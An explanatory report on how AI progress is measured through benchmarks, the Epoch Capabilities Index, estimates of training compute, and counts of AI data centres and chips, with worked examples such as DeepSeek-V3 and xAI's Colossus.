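# Measuring AI progress by training compute and infrastructure

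## What do benchmarks measure, and why look at training inputs as well?

Developers of AI models usually report progress as test scores. Progress also shows in the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, the number of chips used, the length of the training run and the computing power available for experiments. The arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Analysts use such figures to compare developers and forecast later models, and some laws attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute. Much of the interest in these figures comes from problems with the tests.

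A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, is a typical hard benchmark. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the research organisation Epoch AI's page on the original test, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model is allowed to reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the share of problems solved, so strictly it measures how often a model answers these questions correctly under these conditions.

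A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software around the model), which let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning state between requests.

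### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest group of problems, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in about fourteen months. In July 2025, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released that October, scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the model of that name.

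The first and last scores in that series come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model may process per problem tenfold in November 2025, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. The revision may account for some of the jump after March 2026, but it cannot account for most of it. The 6.3% score from July 2025 matches 3 correct answers out of 48 private problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to score on, 3 out of the remaining 29 would be only about 10%.

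A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so a later model can solve only one more, however much better it is. A benchmark also can't separate models when its problems are too hard for them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor made of 68 research problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and four other models all scored zero, so the new benchmark cannot yet rank those four. A benchmark is informative only while models score between these extremes, and that period is short. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

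### Contamination and tuning to the test

A score also loses meaning when test questions or their solutions are in the training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for it on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark but 39.0% on a new set that OpenAI built using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new set may simply be harder, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether that or contamination caused the drops.

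FrontierMath allows a cleaner check of whether access to a benchmark's problems raises scores, and the result is more reassuring. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them, solving 5 of the 28 and 10 of the other 20.

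Tuning is harder to detect. A developer who never sees the questions can still choose training data and methods that raise a particular kind of score without improving much else. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, benchmark scores understate the gap between open and closed models.

### No interval scale

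Even a clean benchmark that is far from saturated does not measure how fast AI is improving. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is "no good y-axis" for AI progress. Measuring speed requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every step is the same size. Test scores do not form such a scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. The score has to track the ability to answer such questions, and that ability has to track the one people care about. Loose relationships are enough to preserve the order of models, but they would have to be nearly exact to preserve the sizes of the gaps between them.

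The apparent shape of AI progress depends on the scale used to measure it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have risen exponentially over the years, while broad indexes of benchmark scores have risen roughly linearly. Lewis regards these as the same trend plotted on two different scales. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes were amounts of capability, this 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all previous AI progress combined, which is hard to believe.

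### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The most developed attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it resembles the item response theory that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The predicted score is

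score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An AI model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens towards 0% when ability is far below difficulty and towards 100% when it is far above, so the statistical model includes the benchmark's floor and ceiling.

When some models take more than one test, their scores make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. In an invented example with both slopes equal to 1, model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. Model B also takes a newer test and scores 27%, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, while model C scores 50% there. C is therefore one unit above B and three above A, although A and C never took the same test. In practice the slopes and difficulties aren't known in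 advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' positions on the scale. They did this by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

Such a fit has no natural zero or unit, because its predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian model, which gives better-founded error ranges.

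The index solves much of the saturation problem. Epoch AI can place GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162 on the same scale, a range that few single tests could cover. The index still depends on a supply of hard new benchmarks, and the difficulty of the newest ones is uncertain because almost every model scores near zero on them. Close rankings are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scores less than one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90% range for each is about six points wide.

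A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat the predicted score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several fell short of it on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Because the index is built only from benchmark scores, contamination and tuning that change those scores also change the index.

Epoch AI describes the ECI's scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the choice of σ and from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Other curves can fit the data just as well. Lewis concedes that a different curve would not change the broad picture, and the more serious worry is which benchmarks exist.

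Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up later the same year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. So did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's tasks are similarly divided between an easy set and a harder one. Lewis suggests that both series may have sped up because the tests changed, but calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration. The ordering of models over several years looks reliable, but claims about a change of pace would be stronger with support from a series that doesn't rely on test questions.

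### Inputs, intermediate results and outputs

Benchmark scores are outputs, meaning they measure what a finished model does. Performance in real use is also an output, and a model's benchmark scores may not match it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None of them met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

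Intermediate results can be measured during training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, one small piece at a time. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Some developers have published curves showing how this loss falls as compute grows. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and tasks, and training rewards good answers and completed work. Pretraining loss describes the model before this stage, so it does not include what reinforcement learning adds.

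Inputs are the compute, chips and time a developer puts into training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Training runs achieve only a fraction of a chip's peak, called the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, networked to work on one job, would take about a month. Analysts express mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to 2 million H100s. If all of those could run as one cluster at the same utilisation, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in three and a half hours.

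A developer uses only some of its chips for final training runs. Others serve users, and the rest are used for research compute, meaning the experiments and trial runs that help the developer decide what to do in the final run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, but these totals combine all three uses and don't show how much paid for experiments.

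Input measures might complement benchmarks in two ways. First, they can provide information earlier. A developer needs chips and power before it can train a model, so the chips that Broadcom shipped in 2026 can go into models that do not exist yet, whereas a benchmark can only test a model that already exists. Second, a count of FLOP has no upper limit and so does not saturate. It also has a true zero, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP is exactly twice 10^25 FLOP, and the count does not depend on which tests are popular.

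An obvious objection to measuring progress by training inputs is that they do not measure results. A failed training run can use as much compute as a successful one. Twice the compute does not mean twice the capability, just as a score of 6 does not mean 50% more mathematics than a score of 4. Lewis applies the same reasoning to prediction error, which has a proper numerical scale but only a loose, nonlinear relation to what people want from a model. Methods also improve. From the ECI data, Ho and colleagues estimate very roughly that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Two models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, one in 2023 and the other in 2026, can therefore differ widely in capability.

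## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so most of the figures in charts and news reports are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI keeps the largest collection, a database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems going back to 1950. If a developer's paper gives the training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it calculates the number of operations from the model's design and data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can also estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

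Published compute figures don't all count operations the same way. Chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused step, which some papers count as a single operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as manufacturers do when they state the speed of their chips, so figures from those papers need to be doubled to match Epoch AI's.

### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This computation, called the forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token.

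Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. At each layer of the network, the software calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because it needs this to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter and the total is 6:

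training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If training goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through, because the others require no arithmetic for that token.

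Epoch AI's worked example for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, illustrates the formula's error. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP for a forward pass on one token. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, and by the 7.5 billion tokens processed in training, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 37% more. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that form lookup tables, which need no arithmetic. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large model's parameters. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the text, which lowers its estimate. That computation grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters.

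### Working from the hardware

The other main method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs. OpenAI reported that training Image GPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Assuming 30% utilisation, the estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

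Epoch AI also had to assume the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, puts the peak of an H100 at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information for both methods, because a count doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation.

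### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is far behind today's best models, but its developer published enough to try both methods. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The count is therefore

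6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the formats relevant here. At the 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, those 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds would allow 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The operation count is 34% of this, which is within Epoch AI's usual range.

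However, DeepSeek trained the model in mixed precision, with some of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Using the chips' peak 8-bit speed in the estimate doubles their theoretical maximum compute and halves the implied utilisation for the same run.

| Peak assumed per chip | Most the chips could have done | Implied utilisation | Estimate if utilisation were 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 10^15 FLOP/s | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 34% | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
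| 8-bit, 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 17% | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last column shows what an outsider would have estimated from the chip-hours alone. The estimate is 17% too high with the 16-bit peak and 2.3 times too high with the 8-bit peak. A utilisation figure is only useful if you know which peak it refers to, and the usual 30–50% utilisation doesn't apply to the 8-bit peak, at least for this run.

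An outsider may not know the number of tokens either. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates it with a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. For all 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the true 14.8 trillion. The paper's formulas then give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with a reported 2.8 million for the whole of training. This good agreement is partly luck, since the same rule applied to the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the true number.

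### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the chips used in training. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of such models from their benchmark scores. It gathers models whose compute and scores are both known, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. It then combines the results from several benchmarks and checks that they stay similar when some scores are left out. It can also factor in what is known about the developer's computing resources.

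The method assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. To make this assumption more plausible, Epoch AI compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But the estimate will still be too high if the developer's methods are better than those of the comparison group.

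Estimates of training compute inferred from benchmark scores are circular when used to study how compute relates to those scores. Suppose known models score 60% with 10^25 FLOP and 80% with 10^26. Another developer finds a better training method and reaches 80% with only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but publishes nothing about the model's compute. An analyst using the curve through the known models would estimate 10^26. Plotting scores against compute would then place the new model exactly on the curve, whatever its true compute was. The relationship would look tighter than it is, and the data wouldn't show the fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't avoid the problem, because the index is built from benchmark scores. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of these analyses and labels them so that users can filter them out.

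Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists benchmark-based estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training cost provides a rough check on the second estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rental price DeepSeek-AI assumes, $2 per chip-hour, and 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, $30 million pays for about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his statement is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

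Epoch AI based its compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only on a remark about cost. According to a note that Willison (2025) published, Anthropic said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, and that it expected future models to be much bigger. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Although the cost remark was vague, the range extends only about a factor of three either way, which is narrower than for many estimates of closed models.

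### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels, each standing for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The label reflects whichever of the recorded compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates.

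An entry is Confident if the developer reported the figures, or if they follow from reported details without further assumptions. An estimate that lacks only the utilisation usually qualifies too. If the true utilisation is between 30% and 50%, picking any number in that range puts the estimate off by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a medical language model, as an example of the kind of ambiguity that can make an entry Likely. Its developers reported one week of training on one V100 but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units, and these details could change the estimate fourfold. Speculative entries rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts that nobody has published. GPT-4 is Speculative because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

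The Speculative band is wide enough to make simple comparisons unreliable. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4, from 2025, this label and an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so its 90% interval runs from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27. The model could therefore be above or below 10^26 FLOP, a threshold used in some laws. If two Speculative estimates differ by a factor of ten, and their errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 22% chance that the model with the lower estimate used more compute.

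Errors in the estimates for different models are often correlated. If an analyst assumes the wrong number format for a whole generation of models, every estimate for that generation is wrong in the same direction. The ranking may still be correct, but averaging over many models won't reduce the shared error.

### What counts as training compute?

Two people with full access to a developer's records could still get different totals by counting different stages of training. Epoch AI's figure includes the compute used to pretrain the model and any base model it builds on. Epoch AI lists compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, in a separate column. It treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if the stage clearly starts from a finished pretrained model. Reinforcement learning may or may not count as fine-tuning under this rule.

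Counting post-training compute barely changes the total for DeepSeek-V3. Everything after pretraining and the extension of the model to longer texts took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. For models with a long reinforcement learning stage, counting that stage can raise the total considerably, and so can counting the compute used to generate the model's practice attempts. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes the usual 6. If training uses one attempt in four and discards the rest, each token used takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for training and 8 for generation, since four tokens are generated for each one used. Leaving out generation would cut the total for this stage from 14 to 6 FLOP per active parameter per token used.

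The hardware method will probably overestimate the compute used in this stage if the estimator assumes the usual 30–50% utilisation. As Nesov explains in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, how fast a large model generates text depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory, so much of their arithmetic capacity can sit idle.

Synthetic data and distillation make it unclear which models' compute to count. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours are too few to include the training of that teacher. Generating the training text can also take a lot of compute. Generating a trillion tokens with a teacher that has a trillion active parameters takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining.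 Epoch AI's rule about base models doesn't clearly apply here, since a teacher is not part of the finished model. When Amodei commented on the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. Without that assurance, the figure could have left out much higher spending on another model.

Adding up the training compute of models that share a base model counts the pretraining run more than once. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on one pretraining run and builds four releases on it, each with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the later training counts towards the total, each release has a training compute of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which fairly describes what went into it. The four figures add up to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, although the developer performed only 10^26.

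A model's FLOP count depends partly on the number format used in training. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches an H100 cluster from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, doubles its FLOP count without using more chips or time. The difference is larger on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov states the format next to each estimate, which makes the figures easier to compare.

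None of this includes research compute. DeepSeek-AI says explicitly that its reported cost of $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure as a test

Outside estimates of a closed model's training compute can seldom be checked against the true figure, because developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic released partial information on December 4, 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some had used far less. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and acknowledged that publishing such numbers would have a downside for Anthropic.

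On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this post repeated the compute figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post about the news, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter. This widens the gap with the outside estimates, many of which cover only pretraining.

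Nesov's estimates are the most useful to compare, because Nesov published the assumptions behind them. Nesov generally guesses how many chips a developer could devote to one run, then assumes three months of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. For a leading model of 2025, Nesov assumed 100,000 H100s, which gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP. For a leading model of 2026, Nesov assumed 200,000, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and thought Claude Mythos 5 was probably a model of this size. Nesov's guess for the Claude Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

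The day after the disclosure, Nesov replied to backslashN with a revised guess for the Opus 4 series. The last two rows of the table below apply the formulas from earlier in this section to the old and new assumptions, with three months taken as 90 days.

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents used for pretraining | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
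| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute from the hardware | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute from counting operations | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware calculation gives a result four times smaller, because there are half as many chips and each has half the peak speed. The operation count falls by about the same factor, because the model is smaller and is trained on fewer tokens per parameter. The close match between the last two rows in each column is not independent confirmation, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the parameter count and Nesov's method derives a model's size from its estimated compute.

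Nesov had also checked the model's size against Anthropic's prices and reports of its profit margins. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so at the same price it should earn a higher margin than those reports suggest. To match the reported margins, Nesov lowered the assumed efficiency of the chips from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. The original guess at the model's size had passed the check despite being too high because the assumed efficiency was also too high, and the two errors cancelled out.

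Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic, reasonably taking the design of the Rubin chips as a sign that leading developers now train mainly in that format. But a chip's design reflects what its maker expects customers to do later, so it is weaker evidence about a model trained earlier on other chips. The number of chips was also a guess. A developer with enough chips for a huge run may still choose a smaller one, for instance to make the model cheaper to serve or to keep chips free for experiments.

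The disclosure doesn't prove that these particular assumptions were wrong, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit and other combinations also satisfy it. With the original 50,000 H100s, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a run of about three weeks instead of three months would give the same 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the Opus 4 models of 2026 are among those Anthropic meant, the product of the assumptions was certainly too high, by a factor of at least three.

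That error is smaller than it may seem, because it would fall just outside Epoch AI's Confident band and well inside its Likely band. No estimate of a closed model based on guessed hardware deserves the Confident label. Epoch AI's entry for Claude Opus 4 holds up reasonably well. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover that model, which dates from 2025. If its successors used less than 10^26 FLOP, the central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 may be somewhat high, but the true value could be many times lower and still fall within the stated range.

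The direction of the errors is more troubling than their size, because two methods that seem independent can agree when both estimates are too high. Inference from benchmark scores overestimates compute when capability gains come from better algorithms, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to these. Estimates from hardware are too high when a developer trains on fewer chips, or for less time, than it could.

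Anthropic didn't say which models are below the limit, and "most" allows the largest to be above it. Nesov suspects that Mythos and Fable are above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is now 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a quarter of the earlier estimate for Mythos 5. "Most models" also need not mean most training runs. If several Opus releases share one base model, as Nesov thinks likely, several of the models below the limit could come from a single modest pretraining run.

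Whether a total includes the compute used to train teacher models may matter even more. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. If so, a total below 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4.8 would be correct but leave out a much larger training run that the model depended on. The reported statements don't establish whether Anthropic's totals include such a teacher, or which number format the operations used.

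Cutting the estimates for other developers by the same factor would also be risky. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though the company can't see their figures. If that is right, the existing estimates for OpenAI and Google may be more accurate than those for Claude were.

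## How are AI clusters counted, and what does their size show?

Hardware-based estimates of training compute depend on the number of chips used in a run, which developers rarely disclose. Outsiders know much more about how many chips exist and where they are. A large cluster needs a building, a power supply and a cooling system, all of which leave traces in public records. Most of the available figures describe data centres rather than clusters, because outsiders can see the buildings but seldom know how the chips inside are connected.

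### Finding the chips

The best-known ranking of large computers, the Top500 list, misses most AI clusters. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and a company gains little by interrupting paid work to run the test that determines the ranking. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar results on it, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

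Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled their own list of AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using company announcements, press reports and existing databases. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model then extracted cluster names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 websites found, leaving about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the performance of the largest system then in operation. The final dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025.

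This approach only finds clusters that somebody has written about. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, with uneven coverage. They found about 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's, and 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google mostly used itself and had little reason to advertise. Chinese owners have become more secretive since US sanctions began, and the researchers withheld the names of Chinese systems so that their sources would not disappear.

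Epoch AI's newer dataset relies more on physical evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains that AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and use the total to estimate the site's IT power, the power its computing equipment needs at full load. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site gave a water flow that converts to 212 MW.

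That match was unusually close. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. This may be a little optimistic for new sites, because the analysts tuned the cooling model partly on the cases they used to check it. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

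Permits can reveal a site's size before construction starts. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs a permit for them, and the application gives their number and capacity. But companies change their plans, some local governments don't publish the documents, and the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use at peak. Analysts get the best results by combining sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

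AI chips can be counted from sales data without finding the buildings that house them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from reported revenue, which was $102.3 billion for computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2025. It divides the hardware part by estimated chip prices, using an estimate of how sales split between models, to get the number of chips. Amazon doesn't report sales of its own Trainium chips this way, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* uses analysts' estimates and the size of Amazon's data centres. The Trainium sales estimates are therefore not independent of the building data. Sales figures also don't show where a chip went or whether it has been switched on.

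Comparing the two datasets shows how much computing capacity remains unlocated. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had found sites with 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, 26% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Coverage is probably much better for the largest sites, because its analysts look for those first and they are hard to hide.

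### From power to chips

Outsiders often know a site's power capacity but not its chip count. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a formula that connects them:

peak power = chips × rated power per chip × server factor × building factor

The server factor of 1.82 covers the other equipment the chips need, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. The building factor covers cooling and electrical losses. Pilz and colleagues set it at 1.10 for 2025.

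The first Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, is a convenient test because Musk disclosed its chips. By February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Both have a rated power of 700 W, so

200,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.10 ≈ 280 MW.

A building factor of 1.08 would give 275 MW. Pilz and colleagues report about 300 MW for the same cluster, but they used the same formula with a server factor of 2.03, so their figure is not an independent check. A document from the local electricity supplier is better evidence. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, the document showed that by May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and xAI had requested another 150 MW. The formula's result is 7% below that total. The comparison is still rough, because a request for power is not a measurement of use and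 the site also had gas generators.

Estimates of a cluster's power depend heavily on what "power" includes. Epoch AI's later *Colossus 1* estimates that the same 200,000 chips needed 278 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling. Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.4 to get the peak for a whole site, or by 1.2 if a large cloud company runs it. At 1.4, Colossus would have needed 389 MW. The older building factor of 1.10 represents average use over a year, whereas a site must be able to cool its chips on the hottest day.

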